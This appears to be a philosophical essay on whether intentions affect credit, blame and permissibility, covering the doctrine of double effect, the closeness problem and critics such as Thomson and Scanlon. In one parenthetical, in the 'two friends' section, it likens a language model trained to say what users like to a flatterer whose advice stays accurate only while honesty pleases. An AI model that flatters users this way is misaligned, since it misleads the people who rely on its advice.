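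Johnson King also proposes giving people partial credit for caring about anything that really matters morally, and more credit the better they understand it. Huck could therefore earn praise for what he cares about in Jim, though not for doing the right thing. So she and Arpaly disagree less about Huck than their verdicts suggest. They disagree more sharply about a fanatic who sincerely believes that an atrocity is his duty. Johnson King is inclined to say that the fanatic's wish to do right is praiseworthy, even if nothing else about him is and he is despicable overall. Arpaly gives no credit for devotion to a bad cause as such, but she makes an exception for someone like Hans Miklas, a young Nazi in a novel by Klaus Mann. Miklas joins the party partly out of a real concern for justice, and he destroys himself by denouncing the regime when it brings more injustice.

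### Two friends give the same advice

Suppose Leila asks two friends, Ruth and Tom, whether a doctor should look at a mole that has changed shape. Both tell her to make an appointment this week, and they are right. Ruth is worried about Leila's health. Tom wants Leila to like him, and he can tell that she has already decided to go. If she had decided not to go, Ruth would still tell her to make an appointment, but Tom would not.

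| If the situation changed | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Leila hopes to hear that the mole is nothing | Still tells her to go | Tells her it is nothing |
| A doctor has cleared the mole, but Leila wants someone to share her fears | Reassures her | Agrees that it looks bad |
| Leila will never know who gave the advice | Gives the same advice | Has no reason to get it right |
| Leila wants help lying to her insurer about when the mole changed | May help, for Leila's sake | Helps, to please her |

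Tom earns no credit on any of these accounts. Arpaly would praise Ruth, since Leila's health is what makes the advice right. Herman would ask about the insurer, because unchecked concern for a friend could lead Ruth into fraud. Sliwa and Johnson King would ask whether Ruth was also concerned to do the right thing. She may not have thought of her advice in those terms during an ordinary conversation about a mole, but Johnson King could still give her partial credit for caring about Leila's well-being.

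Now suppose that all of Tom's friends like frank and accurate advice. He would then advise them as well as Ruth does, year after year, while caring only about being liked. He is Arpaly's shopkeeper in a world where honesty always pays, and she would still deny him credit. She treats reliable conduct as evidence of concern and no more than that. A teacher who has not missed a class in 26 years is probably devoted to his students, but not if he would have been just as punctual managing children in a dangerous fireworks factory. For someone who only needs good advice, though, Tom is as useful as Ruth until he meets a friend who prefers flattery. (The same goes for a language model that has learned to say what its users like.)

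### The same reasons in wrongdoing

Arpaly applies her account to cases of blame by imagining that Jeanne tells Joseph to shut up and hurts his feelings. If Jeanne comes from a place where people say this all the time and has never met anyone who minded, she hurts him by accident. If she is venting after a long day and ignores the obvious effect on him, she is to blame for caring too little. She is more to blame if she says it because she enjoys hurting people, since Joseph's pain is then her reason for speaking.

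Arpaly's comparison between the versions of Jeanne holds only when the wrong is the same and other things are equal. She thinks that someone who kills for profit, without wanting anyone to suffer, is much worse than a manager who enjoys unnerving his staff, so in her view people who want to cause harm are not always worse than people who are indifferent to it.

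## The case for double effect: intended harm as worse than foreseen harm

Defenders of double effect think that an agent's intentions affect what she may do, as well as how much credit or blame she deserves. Most moral philosophers believed something like this until the late 1960s, according to McMahan, but the consensus has since broken down.

### Aquinas on killing an attacker

Aquinas usually gets the credit for the doctrine, although he asked a narrower question, whether a private person may kill in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* contrasts him with Augustine, who thought private self-defence always involves too much self-love. Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. A defender's blow saves her life and kills her attacker. If she intends only to save her life, the killing is "beside the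 intention" and she may strike.

Aquinas adds that a person defending herself acts unlawfully if she uses more force than she needs, even though her aim is good. On one reading, he means that killing must not be the goal that guides how she fights. Suppose a woman pushes an attacker down a flight of stairs and he lies unconscious at the bottom. She can stop there if she wanted only to be safe, but if she wanted him dead, she still has to go down and kill him.

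### The four conditions

Later Catholic writers turned these remarks into a test. In Joseph Mangan's version from 1949, a person may do something that she expects to have a good effect and a bad effect only if it meets four conditions:

1. **The act:** what she does is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. **The intention:** she intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. **The causal order:** the bad effect is not what brings about the good one.
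4. **The proportion:** she has a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect.

Besides the two bombers, the standard examples are a hysterectomy and a craniotomy. In the first, a surgeon removes the cancerous womb of a pregnant woman, knowing that the fetus will die. In the second, a surgeon crushes the skull of a fetus during labour because the woman will die otherwise. Foot (1967) explains in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* that Catholics used the doctrine to allow the hysterectomy and forbid the craniotomy. Many non-Catholics were outraged, since the fetus dies in both operations.

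The condition that the act not be bad in itself is easy to apply to the tactical bomber and the cancer surgeon. Attacking a military facility in a just war and removing a diseased organ are both acceptable kinds of act. But the terror bomber also attacks a military facility, and a craniotomy is also a way of delivering a fetus that would otherwise kill its mother. To judge whether these acts are bad in themselves, we must first decide which description of them counts, and that usually means asking what the agent intends.

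The tactical bomber meets the condition about intention, but the terror bomber does not. The cancer surgeon also meets it, because she would perform the same operation if her patient were not pregnant. Traditional moralists say that the surgeon who performs the craniotomy intends to kill, however sorry she is. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart disagreed, pointing out that the death of the fetus does nothing to save the mother and so is not, strictly speaking, a means.

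The causal condition requires that the good result not come about through the harm. The terror bomber fails it because his side wins through the deaths of children. The tactical bomber meets it because his side wins through the enemy's loss of a facility. The surgeon who removes a pregnant cancer patient's womb also meets it, since the death of the fetus contributes nothing to her recovery. This condition usually gives the same verdict as the one about intention, but not always. Suppose a tactical bomber can choose between two equally important facilities and picks the one beside the hospital because he hates the enemy's children. He meets the causal condition, since their deaths don't help to win the war, but he fails the condition about intention because he intends their deaths as an end.

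### What proportionality adds

Proportionality can't explain why Catholics treated the two operations differently, because each surgeon is trying to save a woman's life. Its purpose is to rule out unintended harms that are not worth causing. Foot gives the example of merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. She compares them to imaginary gravediggers who hand out the same oil to get more business. The gravediggers intend people to die and the merchants do not, but Foot considers both groups murderers. Earning a living is not a good enough reason to poison anyone, even as a side effect. Likewise, a doctor may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if he intends only to relieve the pain.

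The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports five considerations from the Catholic tradition for weighing a harmful effect: how bad it is, how far it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strongly the agent is obliged to prevent it. Michael Walzer, a theorist of just war, added that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some risk or burden themselves to reduce it. So a tactical bomber who could wait for a hospital to move its patients may have to do so, even if the delay makes his flight more dangerous.

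Some critics, including Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre, think that this condition is too vague. They argue that once someone spells out why a particular harm is permissible, those reasons are enough and double effect adds nothing. This is convincing for risky surgery, where the patient's consent and the fact that they will die without the operation matter much more. It is less convincing for the bombers, because the two raids have the same harms and benefits. Anyone who thinks that only one raid is permissible has to explain the difference by something other than those harms and benefits.

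### The judge and the tram driver

Foot found the doctrine attractive because it explains a pair of judgments that are otherwise puzzling. In one case, rioters are holding five hostages, and a judge can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the other, the driver of a runaway tram can steer from a track where five men are working onto a track where there is one. In both cases, acting would save five people and kill one. Yet most people think the driver should steer onto the other track, and are appalled by the idea of the judge framing someone. They are still appalled if a private citizen does the killing, so that no court is corrupt.

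Double effect offers an explanation, since the judge needs the innocent man to die and the driver does not need anyone to die. If the man on the track saves himself by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver has no reason to kill him, but if the hanging fails, the judge must find another way to kill the innocent man. Foot warns that this contrast partly reflects how certain each death is, rather than intention. She also considers a tyrant who threatens to torture five people unless we torture one. If intention made no difference, he could make torture our duty by threatening something worse.

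Foot came to prefer another explanation. She argued that the duty not to injure people is generally stronger than the duty to help them. The driver must injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible, whereas the judge would be injuring one man to help five. But Fitzpatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, points out that this explanation does not distinguish the two bombers, because both injure people. Foot later thought that both distinctions matter.

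### Nagel on letting evil be one's guide

Even if double effect fits people's judgments, its defenders must still explain why aiming at a harm should be worse than knowingly causing it. Nagel (1979) argues in *The Limits of Objectivity* that someone who aims at evil, even as a means, lets evil guide his actions. Nagel thinks evil ought to repel us, so he compares this person to a swimmer heading straight into a current. The terror bomber fits this description because he would have reason to try again if the children survived.

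Nagel was also trying to explain why morality seems to limit what each person does, rather than requiring everyone to minimise total wrongdoing. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) use the example of twisting someone's arm. Most people think they have a reason not to twist an arm themselves, beyond any reason to reduce arm-twisting in general. If they had only the general reason, it would be right to twist one arm whenever that stopped someone else from twisting two. A rule about what a person may aim at applies directly to that person's own conduct.

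The philosopher Jonathan Bennett replied that the phrase "guided by evil" makes people think of someone who is attracted to evil for its own sake. The terror bomber isn't like that, and he may hate what he is doing and wish there were another way to end the war. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless add a dilemma. If "evil" means wrongdoing, it is circular to say that an act is wrong because it aims at evil. If it means something bad for a person, aiming at it is sometimes fine, as when someone deliberately injures an attacker.

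A defender can answer that an attacker's guilt cancels the usual objection to intending harm, as a patient's consent does when a surgeon amputates a leg. Nagel's claim then applies only to harming innocent people who have not consented. He describes the terror bomber's position well, but it is still not obvious why the children have a stronger complaint against a bomber who aims at their deaths than against one who foresees them and bombs anyway.

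### Quinn on using people

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) tries to identify that complaint. Borrowing from Kant, he argues that someone who harms people as a means presumes that they are available for his purposes. The tactical bomber may also treat the children badly, by assuming that their lives matter less than his target. But the terror bomber further assumes that he may give them a part in his plan. In Quinn's example, if the victims had good bomb shelters, the terror bomber would need them to stay outside, while the tactical bomber would have no reason to want that.

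Bennett suggested that being used might be better than being ignored, since the tactical bomber treats his victims "as nothing". Fitzpatrick finds this unpersuasive. A tactical bomber may have thought hard about the children who would die and gone ahead only because the target was overwhelmingly important. It is hard to see how planning to exploit their deaths would show them more respect.

Reibetanz (1998) raises a more serious difficulty. She argues that the objectionable reasons Quinn describes can also motivate some of the acts that double effect is meant to permit. If those reasons make an act wrong, they make these acts wrong too. Using people is also not wrong in itself, since passengers use taxi drivers to get home. Quinn's argument therefore depends on the claim that using someone makes an uninvited harm worse. If one mother learned that her son died because he was near a target,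 and another learned that her son died because his death was useful, many people would expect the second mother to be angrier. But someone who doubts that the raids differ morally could explain her anger as a response to the pilot's attitude.

### Holton on rules that resist excuses

The third rationale is about temptation. Holton (2017), in *We don't torture*, compares two presidents who used those words. George W. Bush made a false factual claim when he said them in 2005, whereas Barack Obama was also making a resolution when he said them in 2009. People need resolutions because temptation affects their judgment as well as their desires. Holton cites an experiment in which dieters lost more weight if they had planned to freeze any leftovers immediately. The benefit disappeared if the plan included their reason, to stay slim, because thinking about it led them to reconsider.

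Holton thinks that moral resolutions work similarly, although he admits there is little experimental evidence. Someone who believes that torture could be justified in an extreme case may still do best by refusing to consider it. Otherwise he will keep deciding that his own case is extreme. After 2001, lawyers in the Bush administration decided that causing physical pain counted as torture only if the pain was about as intense as that of a serious injury, such as organ failure. Two retired Marine generals wrote that flexibility about torture at the top spreads rapidly down the chain of command.

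Holton connects this with double effect by asking whether a government could write an equally good rule that did not mention intentions. A promise to treat prisoners as well as circumstances permit would be useless, because interrogators would say that the circumstances required torture. A ban on waterboarding and sleep deprivation would encourage people to invent new methods. A ban on causing any pain or humiliation would cover too much, since capture is humiliating and medical treatment can hurt. The word "torture" avoids these problems, and its meaning includes an intention. So do the meanings of "murder", "steal" and "defraud", which is why it sounds odd to say that someone murdered a man unintentionally.

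This is a good reason to put intentions into rules, but it gives limited support to double effect. Holton concedes that a useful resolution does not by itself make an act impermissible. He also suspects that intention matters little to permissibility in euthanasia and war, where philosophers have most often applied the doctrine. People can also weaken a rule about intention by reinterpreting it, as the lawyers did when they narrowed the meaning of "torture".

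Anscombe, who accepted a form of double effect, worried about a similar abuse. In a passage quoted in First Things' *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect*, she mocks the idea that people can make any act lawful by giving themselves "a little speech" about what they mean to be doing. If a bomber could choose his intention this way, the doctrine would forbid him almost nothing.

### The closeness problem

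Even sincere people can describe their aims very narrowly. Foot imagines a party of potholers whose leader, a fat man, gets stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping the others behind him as floodwater rises. The others have a stick of dynamite. They might say that they do not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". They could add that his death does not help them escape, because they need only a clear exit. Foot thinks that defenders of double effect should reject this excuse as ridiculous. But these defenders then need a way to tell when a harm is so close to what someone intends that it counts as intended. This is the closeness problem.

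Bennett showed that the terror bomber can use the same excuse. He only needs the enemy to believe that the civilians are dead, so his plan would still work if they looked dead until the surrender and then got up unharmed. *Plans and their Accomplishment* adds the case of a gunman whose instructions are to enter a zoo at night and kill the first mammal he sees. The first one he sees is the zookeeper, and he shoots him. At his trial, he says that he intended to kill a mammal and did not care whether it was human.

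Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, and Fitzpatrick both reply, roughly, that the bomber has left out a step. He wants the civilians to look dead, but he has no harmless way of making them look that way, so he has chosen to kill them. It makes no difference that he would have welcomed a miracle in which the bombs only knocked people out, because he was not relying on one.

But the bomber has a better excuse, because he can say that he makes people look dead by hitting them with a blast, and that their deaths are a further result of the blast. The potholers can say something similar, since they do not blow the man up by killing him.

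McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, shows that defenders of the doctrine threaten Aquinas's account of self-defense if they say that the terror bomber intends the civilians' deaths because these are too close to their looking dead. Suppose a woman can stop a murderous attacker only by firing a flame-thrower at him from a few feet away. Followers of Aquinas want to say that she intends to stop him and only foresees his death. But if the civilians' deaths are too close to their looking dead, then the attacker's death seems too close to his being stopped. Defenders could then use closeness to condemn the terror bomber only by giving up the self-defense case from which the doctrine came.

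### When a means makes up the harm

Fitzpatrick's solution is to distinguish between causing a harm and constituting it. When the driver steers a trolley onto a side track, the turn causes a man's death further along, but the turn and the death are different events. When the dynamite goes off, the destruction of the potholer's body is his death. Fitzpatrick says that the potholers cannot aim at destroying his body without aiming at his death, just as an archer cannot aim at a spot on a target without aiming at the target. A person can intend a means that only causes a harm without intending the harm, but she cannot do so if she knows that the means constitutes the harm.

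This does not depend on how certain the harm is, so the driver may be sure that the man on the side track will die and still not intend his death. It also gives the traditional verdicts on the two operations. Crushing a fetus's skull constitutes killing it or gravely injuring it, whereas removing a womb only starts a process that soon kills the fetus inside.

Fitzpatrick makes an exception for relations that depend on other people's rules. If a university denies financial aid to anyone with an F, getting an F constitutes losing aid. But a teacher who gives a student the F he deserves can still say that the loss of aid is the university's doing and not part of her aim.

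Fitzpatrick's distinction has several drawbacks. He openly accepts that some cases between an explosion and a wound that kills days later will be unclear, but replies that dusk does not stop anyone from telling day from night. The distinction also makes slow deaths easier to excuse. Fitzpatrick says that a woman who cuts an attacker to distract him need not intend his death the next day. By the same reasoning, a terror bomber who needs his victims only to look very ill would intend their illness but not their deaths a month later.

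His treatment of area bombing also fits awkwardly with the hysterectomy. He argues that a pilot who flattens a whole district to kill one militant cannot claim to be aiming only at the militant, because destroying an area constitutes destroying the people in it. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who treats the cancer by destroying the womb in place, along with the fetus, would apparently intend the fetus's death. That is hard to believe, because only the surgical technique has changed. Her purpose is the same as before, and the fetus is just as irrelevant to it.

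### When the agent intends the involvement

Quinn tried to avoid the problem by dropping the requirement that the agent intend harm. In his version, it is enough that the agent deliberately involves people in something to further his purpose, and that their involvement contributes to the harm they suffer. Quinn calls this direct agency and says it needs a stronger justification than indirect agency, in which the victims have no such part in the plan. The terror bomber certainly intends his bombs to hit civilians, so he exercises direct agency whether or not he needs them dead.

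This solves Bennett's puzzle neatly, but it applies to too many acts. A court that summons someone for jury duty deliberately involves him in its work and harms him by restricting his liberty, yet nobody thinks it needs a special excuse. Quinn therefore limits his principle to acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the agent intended.

McMahan argues that the principle then covers too little. A man asks his rich uncle to go out in a storm and roll up the car windows, hoping that lightning will kill him and release the inheritance. The odds are about one in a million, but lightning does strike him. The request does not violate the uncle's rights, so Quinn cannot say that this nephew acts worse than one who just wants a dry car. In another case, a passer-by may be entitled to refuse first aid to an accident victim because of a small risk of infection. It seems much worse if she would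 have accepted that risk but refuses because she sees his donor card and two of her friends need organs. If the victim has no right to her help, Quinn's principle does not distinguish this refusal from one based on the risk of infection.

Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, argue that the problem of closeness returns even when the agent violates the victim's rights. In their example, Jack is in the library and wants to ask Mary for a date without Sam listening, so he lies to Sam about music at a coffeehouse. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way there. Jack has violated Sam's right not to be deceived, used him for a purpose and contributed to his death, yet he is nothing like a terror bomber. Quinn could reply that Jack only needed Sam to leave the library and that the drive, which led to the harm, was incidental. But then the terror bomber could say that he only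 needed the civilians to look dead and that killing them was incidental.

Fitzpatrick deals with Jack by requiring the agent to know that the involvement will be harmful, but he has a different counterexample. A pilot plans to bomb an empty city so that the enemy government, watching from a distance, will believe that thousands have died. At the last minute he learns that the population has returned, and he bombs the city anyway. The people are of no use to him, since he was ready to bomb the city without them, so this is indirect agency on Quinn's definition, yet it seems about as bad as terror bombing.

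McMahan's repair keeps direct agency but replaces the condition about rights. The new condition covers an act if the agent intends to affect someone in a way that is bad for that person, that she knows is the same thing as a harm under another description, or that she believes will be enough to cause serious harm or make it very likely. It covers the hopeful nephew, because he intends to expose his uncle to a risk. It also covers jury duty, but McMahan says that certain facts cancel the usual objection, including the person's consent, his guilt, and a duty to do what the agent intends for him.

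McMahan's account, too, gives up Aquinas's explanation of self-defence, which relied on the defender's intention. The woman with the flame-thrower knows that stopping her attacker will kill him, so on McMahan's account her act belongs in the same category as intending to kill him. She may fire because he is guilty, and it no longer matters whether she wants him dead or only wants to stop him. McMahan thinks that most people will find this plausible, and it probably is.

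### Keeping or dropping the intention

Nelkin and Rickless (2015) argued that the main solutions to the closeness problem all fail. They defend a principle related to Quinn's and do not conclude that intentions are irrelevant. Stuchlik (2021) defends the traditional doctrine against the closeness objection in the chapter *The Closeness Problem*. The preceding chapter develops an account of intentional action from Anscombe, and the book also connects double effect with solidarity. Chyrowicz (2023) returned to the problem, which Foot posed in 1967, in *Niebezpieczne związki* ("Dangerous Liaisons").

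*Objective Double Effect* proposes a more radical change. On this version, benefits to some people count less in favour of an act, or not at all, if they come at the expense of others. The verdict depends on how the benefits actually come about, so nobody has to decide what the potholers or the terror bomber intended. But the deaths in McMahan's two raids frighten the enemy equally, so if only the actual route from harm to benefit matters, both pilots should get the same verdict.

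## The case against: intention as a fact about the agent, not the act

Many philosophers think the two pilots should get the same verdict, because a pilot's intention is a fact about him and not about the raid. Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, calls this view the "Irrelevance-of-Intention-to-Permissibility Thesis". It holds that whether someone may do a thing does not depend on the intention she would do it with. Thomson bases it on a broader claim about fault. A person can do something wrong without being at fault, for instance through an innocent mistake, and Thomson thinks she can also be at fault for doing something she was permitted to do.

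### Motives at a moment's notice

An older argument comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross (1939), in *The General Nature of What Is Right*. He considers a man who repays a debt only to avoid a lawsuit, and another who repays it to tempt his creditor into reckless speculation. Ross argues that both men have done what they ought to do, though it seems natural to say that neither has. "I can cultivate motives", he writes, "but I cannot manufacture them". Acting from love, for example, means thinking that an act would be good for someone and wanting to do it for that reason. Nobody can produce a thought or a desire on the spot, and a duty applies here and now, so having the right motive can't be part of the duty.

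Ross adds a second argument against a duty to act from a sense of duty. Someone who repays a debt from a sense of duty acts on the thought that repaying it is her duty. But on the view he is attacking, her duty is to repay it from a sense of duty, not simply to repay it, so the view requires her to act on a false thought. If she corrects the thought by adding the motive to it, the same problem arises for the corrected thought, and so on without end.

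Ross says that both debtors do their duty by paying, but that their motives largely determine the moral worth of what they do. A man who always pays his debts from selfishness has also neglected a separate duty to cultivate a sense of duty over time.

The argument about false thoughts does not affect double effect, which only forbids certain aims and does not require anyone to act from duty. The argument about choice might affect it, and Scanlon applied a version of that argument to intentions in his 2008 book *Moral Dimensions*. According to *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer 2010), Scanlon thinks that permissibility applies only to options a person can choose between, and that people cannot choose what to see as a reason. Scanlon's example is a politician who rescues a man she hates, only because the man's heir is her rival and would spend the inheritance on his own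 campaign. If she cannot choose to act for a better reason, telling her that she must seems pointless, and surely she may rescue him.

McMahan replies that defenders of double effect need not tell her that. They say that people must not act for wrongful reasons, which still allows people to act for many unimpressive ones, such as wanting to limit a rival's campaign funds or refraining from theft out of fear of prison. He also argues that Scanlon's premise would wrongly excuse a man who lets a stranger die when he could save her with almost no sacrifice. The man would gain nothing by saving her and is indifferent to her need. Her need is the only reason he has to save her, and he can't choose to see it as a reason, so Scanlon's premise implies that he does nothing wrong.

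Walen (2004), in *Permissibly Encouraging the Impermissible*, points out that people can at least choose their plans. A doctor who fears prosecution for euthanasia can adopt a plan to relieve pain instead. She might give the same dose under either plan, but if the patient survived without pain, only the euthanasia plan would have failed. Ross's argument is therefore fairly convincing about motives, such as love, but much less so about intentions.

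### The pilot who looks inward

Thomson imagines a pilot who has been ordered to carry out a raid like the two bombers' and asks us beforehand whether he may. She says it would be very strange to answer that he may if he would be aiming at the munitions factory but not if he would be aiming at the children, and that nobody thinks he should settle the question by "looking inward" to find out what he intends. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's paper, Scanlon adapts the example to a commander who describes a planned raid to the prime minister and asks whether it is permissible. The prime minister would ask about the target and the likely deaths, and would hardly say that the answer depends on what the commander would intend.

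McMahan answers that a conscientious person usually decides what she may do before she forms an intention, so she would not yet find one if she looked inward. A terror bomber is different because he already has a plan. He might want to know whether he may drop the bombs for the reason he has in mind, and we can tell him that he may not, because frightening the enemy does not justify killing children. This explains why Thomson's conversation sounds odd. But her pilot was asking whether he may drop the bombs at all, and McMahan's answer doesn't show that he may not. Thomson, however, allows that advice such as "you may do it, but not for that reason" can be odd and still true.

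### Alfred and the malicious doctor

In Thomson's next case, Alfred wants his sick wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that Alfred may surely give it to her, since she needs it to live.

Defenders of double effect can say that Alfred may give his wife the drug, and may even be required to, but not with the intention of killing her. But Alfred thinks the drug is poison, so he has no decent reason to give it to her. McMahan points out that a loving husband with the same mistaken belief would have the same problem. The example therefore tests whether permissibility depends on the facts or on the agent's beliefs, as well as whether it depends on his intention.

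The doctor who relishes her patient's death raises a different difficulty. The patient is dying in great pain, he wants the drug, and nothing else will help. If the doctor's intention determined whether she could give him the drug, he might have to wait until a kinder doctor came on duty. Thomson adds, in a 1999 passage quoted in Frugé's *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect* (2019), that he would also have to go on suffering if the only available doctor could not work out what she intended.

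Frances Kamm, another leading critic of double effect, reaches a similar conclusion in four steps, which Frugé also sets out:

1. A doctor may give morphine to relieve pain, knowing that it will kill the patient, if death is a lesser evil for him than the pain.
2. Doctors may intentionally cause a patient other lesser evils for his greater good, such as brief pain that prevents a permanent coma.
3. When death is a lesser evil for someone, it is morally no different from other lesser evils.
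4. So a doctor may intentionally cause death when only death will end the pain.

Someone who thinks that killing is special will reject the third step. Even if the argument succeeds, it depends on the same person receiving both the harm and the benefit. Frugé notes that this makes the argument less plausible for air strikes, where the children die and other people benefit.

Liao (2012), in *Intentions and Moral Permissibility*, argues that the cases Thomson, Kamm and Scanlon use contain confounding factors, and that intentions can affect permissibility in cases without such factors. This criticism seems fair for the cases of Alfred, who is mistaken about the drug, and the dying patient, who has asked for it. The case of the two pilots is a better test, because neither pilot is mistaken and the children have not consented.

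### Kinds of act and possible intentions

FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, replies that Thomson has misunderstood double effect. On his version, which Frugé explains in detail, the doctrine is about types of act, not what a particular person intends. An act is permissible if a worthy enough end could justify it and someone could pursue that end through the act without intending anything illicit as a means. A good pilot could bomb the munitions factory for its military importance, so anyone may bomb it, including a pilot who wants to kill the children. But if a town has no military target, bombing it could be justified only by what the deaths would achieve, and nobody could act on that justification without aiming at the deaths.

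Frugé objects that a bad pilot could also bomb the factory. If the possibility of a good intention makes the raid permissible, then the possibility of a bad one should make it impermissible, and the same raid would be both. He sees no reason to favour the good intention, especially since the terror bomber actually has the bad one.

There does seem to be a reason, however. People can do almost anything with a bad aim. A man might feed a hungry child to win the trust of parents he plans to rob. If possible bad intentions made acts impermissible, hardly anything would be allowed, whereas one good justification is enough to show that a person may do something. So FitzPatrick can probably answer Frugé. But he concedes a good deal to Thomson, because in his version the terror bomber's own intention no longer affects whether the bomber may fly the mission.

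### Encouraging someone to act wrongly

Thomson also argues from what other people may want. If we love the dying patient, we want the doctor to give him the drug, whatever her intention. But if it were impermissible for her to give it, we should be ashamed of wanting her to. Thomson thinks we have nothing to be ashamed of and concludes that the doctor may give it.

Walen denies that it is always wrong to encourage an impermissible act. We can encourage the doctor to give the drug without encouraging her to give it in order to kill. In a harder case, Ben is about to murder Ana, and Charlie, who does not know this, is about to murder Ben. Deborah sees everything but has time only to shout "Shoot!" or "Do not shoot!" Walen regards Charlie's act as morally equivalent to attempted murder but thinks Deborah may shout "Shoot!" to save Ana. He admits that she is relying on Charlie's murderous intention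 and so bears some responsibility for the wrong Charlie does to Ben.

In Walen's hardest case, an air-base commander called Henry urgently needs a munitions factory destroyed, but all his pilots are ill. Irving, who is not under his command, offers to fly the mission if Henry lets him do so as a terror bomber. If the factory is too well defended, Irving will bomb the best civilian target he can find. Walen thinks Henry may let him attack the factory with a terror bomber's intention but may not promise to protect him from prosecution if he bombs civilians elsewhere. If Irving insists on that promise, Henry may have to choose between making it dishonestly and giving up the raid.

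Walen concludes that there is a strong presumption against encouraging impermissible acts, but that good results can outweigh it, especially when only the agent's intention makes the act wrong. McMahan agrees that preventing wrongdoing matters little compared with preventing harm. He would rather stop 101 people from stumbling off a cliff than stop 100 others from being pushed.

These replies defeat Thomson's argument, but they make a bad intention look like a rather minor wrong. If a bad intention gives other people so little reason to interfere, a critic can ask how it differs from a fault in the agent. Walen answers that people deserve punishment only for impermissible acts, and that they deserve it for some acts only if they have a bad intention. A critic who separates fault from wrongdoing, as Thomson does, could reject the first claim.

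### Three hospital cases

Scanlon thinks intention usually does not matter, but he tries to explain why it seems to. In his first case, Drug Shortage, five patients in Room B and one in Room A will die of the same disease without treatment. The hospital has enough medicine for the five, but the patient in Room A is so ill that he would need all of it. Everyone agrees that the doctors may save the five.

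In Transplant, the five need organs instead. The doctors could get them by giving a lethal injection to someone who has come in for a check-up, but everyone agrees that they are not permitted to do this. One explanation is that the doctors would kill one person in Transplant, whereas in Drug Shortage they only let one person die.

Scanlon's third case, Drug/Transplant, rules out this explanation. The five need organs, and the patient in Room A needs the drug. If he dies of his disease, his organs will save the five. As in Drug Shortage, the doctors would only be withholding a drug, yet everyone Scanlon asked thought they must give it to him. The obvious difference from Drug Shortage is that they would be withholding it so that he would die.

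This is not just because doctors have special duties. Scanlon imagines a driver who hears that a car carrying medicine to a dying man has broken down. The driver may leave that car stranded in order to help another car that is carrying medicine to five people, but he may not leave it stranded so that five people can have the dying man's organs.

Scanlon's explanation is that people use moral principles in two ways, to decide what to do and to criticise how someone decided. Suppose a man breaks a promise to make money. Afterwards, we can criticise him for treating the money as a good enough reason. But if he had asked beforehand why he should keep his promise, we would have said that he had promised, not that he would be breaking it for money. Breaking his word was wrong because he had promised, and his reason for doing it shows a fault in how he decided.

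The same is true in Drug/Transplant. The patient's need is a strong reason to give him the drug. Other patients' need for the drug can justify withholding it from him, but their need for his organs cannot. Scanlon suggests that this is because each person has a special claim over his own body. Doctors who withhold the drug to get his organs do intend his death, but their act is wrong because they have no adequate reason to withhold it. Similarly, the rules of war allow some civilian deaths in attacks on military targets, but civilians are not military targets even if killing them would shorten the war.

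*Intention and (Im)permissibility* (2007) describes a test, based on Scanlon's approach, in which we remove the bad intention from a wrongful act and suppose that the agent was merely negligent. For example, buying poison for a neighbour is still wrong if you have good reason to think he is trying to kill his wife, even if you do not want her to die. The test shows that some acts would be wrong even without the bad intention, but not that a bad intention never makes an otherwise acceptable act wrong.

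The hospital cases have a similar limit. Drug Shortage and Drug/Transplant differ in what the five patients need as well as in what the doctors intend, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. A better test would keep Drug Shortage but give the doctor a grudge against the patient in Room A. It is hard to believe that the grudge would mean she had to let the other five die, and this supports Scanlon's view.

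McMahan challenges Scanlon's account of war with a third bomber. This pilot's enemy holds regular referendums on the war and surrenders automatically if support falls below a certain level. He bombs a district full of the war's supporters, and their deaths bring support below that level, ending the war without terrorising anyone. Scanlon would presumably want to forbid this. But McMahan points out that military advantage matters only because it leads to victory. He asks why civilians may die as a result of gaining that advantage, but not when their deaths lead directly to victory.

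Scanlon could reply that the deaths cause the victory in one case and are only a by-product of its cause in the other. McMahan doubts that this difference matters apart from anyone's intentions, and he cites an argument from the philosopher Victor Tadros. Suppose a falling asteroid knocks a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. This seems no better than if the asteroid had knocked a man into the trolley's path and his body had stopped it.

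Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen raises a further problem, which McMahan also reports. A pilot who kills civilians to demoralise enemy soldiers gains a military advantage by terrorism if the soldiers desert. Scanlon could tighten his rule to exclude this, but McMahan objects that Scanlon would then need a separate exception for each kind of case, whereas double effect explains them all with a single principle.

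### Whether victims can complain about intentions

In a passage that McMahan quotes, Kamm says that the terror bomber's victims have no right that he act only for good reasons. If the tactical bomber may drop the same bombs on them, they cannot object to the terror bomber's raid just because his intention is bad. Quinn, by contrast, thought that people have a stronger right against being harmed as a means.

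McMahan replies with a case he calls the Altruistic Killer. A murderer is about to kill an innocent man. A woman could save the man by shooting the murderer, but her gun's recoil would break several of her bones, so she is not required to. She would normally accept the injury, but she knows that the man's organs could save several other people, so she decides to let him die. Then she realises that the murderer might damage the organs, so she shoots the innocent man in the head herself, breaking her bones anyway.

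The man would have died at the same time if she had done nothing, so Kamm's reasoning seems to imply that he has no complaint against her. Yet almost everyone who distinguishes killing from letting die will think that he had a right that she not kill him. McMahan argues that if people can have that right even when respecting it leaves them no better off, they might also have a stronger right against intended harm.

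McMahan considers an objection based on Bernard Williams's story of a traveller who meets a soldier about to execute twenty villagers. The soldier offers to release nineteen if the traveller kills one. Most people think the traveller may do it, because the villager would have died anyway. McMahan leaves open exactly how this differs from his own case, but he points out that the woman in his case could have saved the man and instead used his death to help others.

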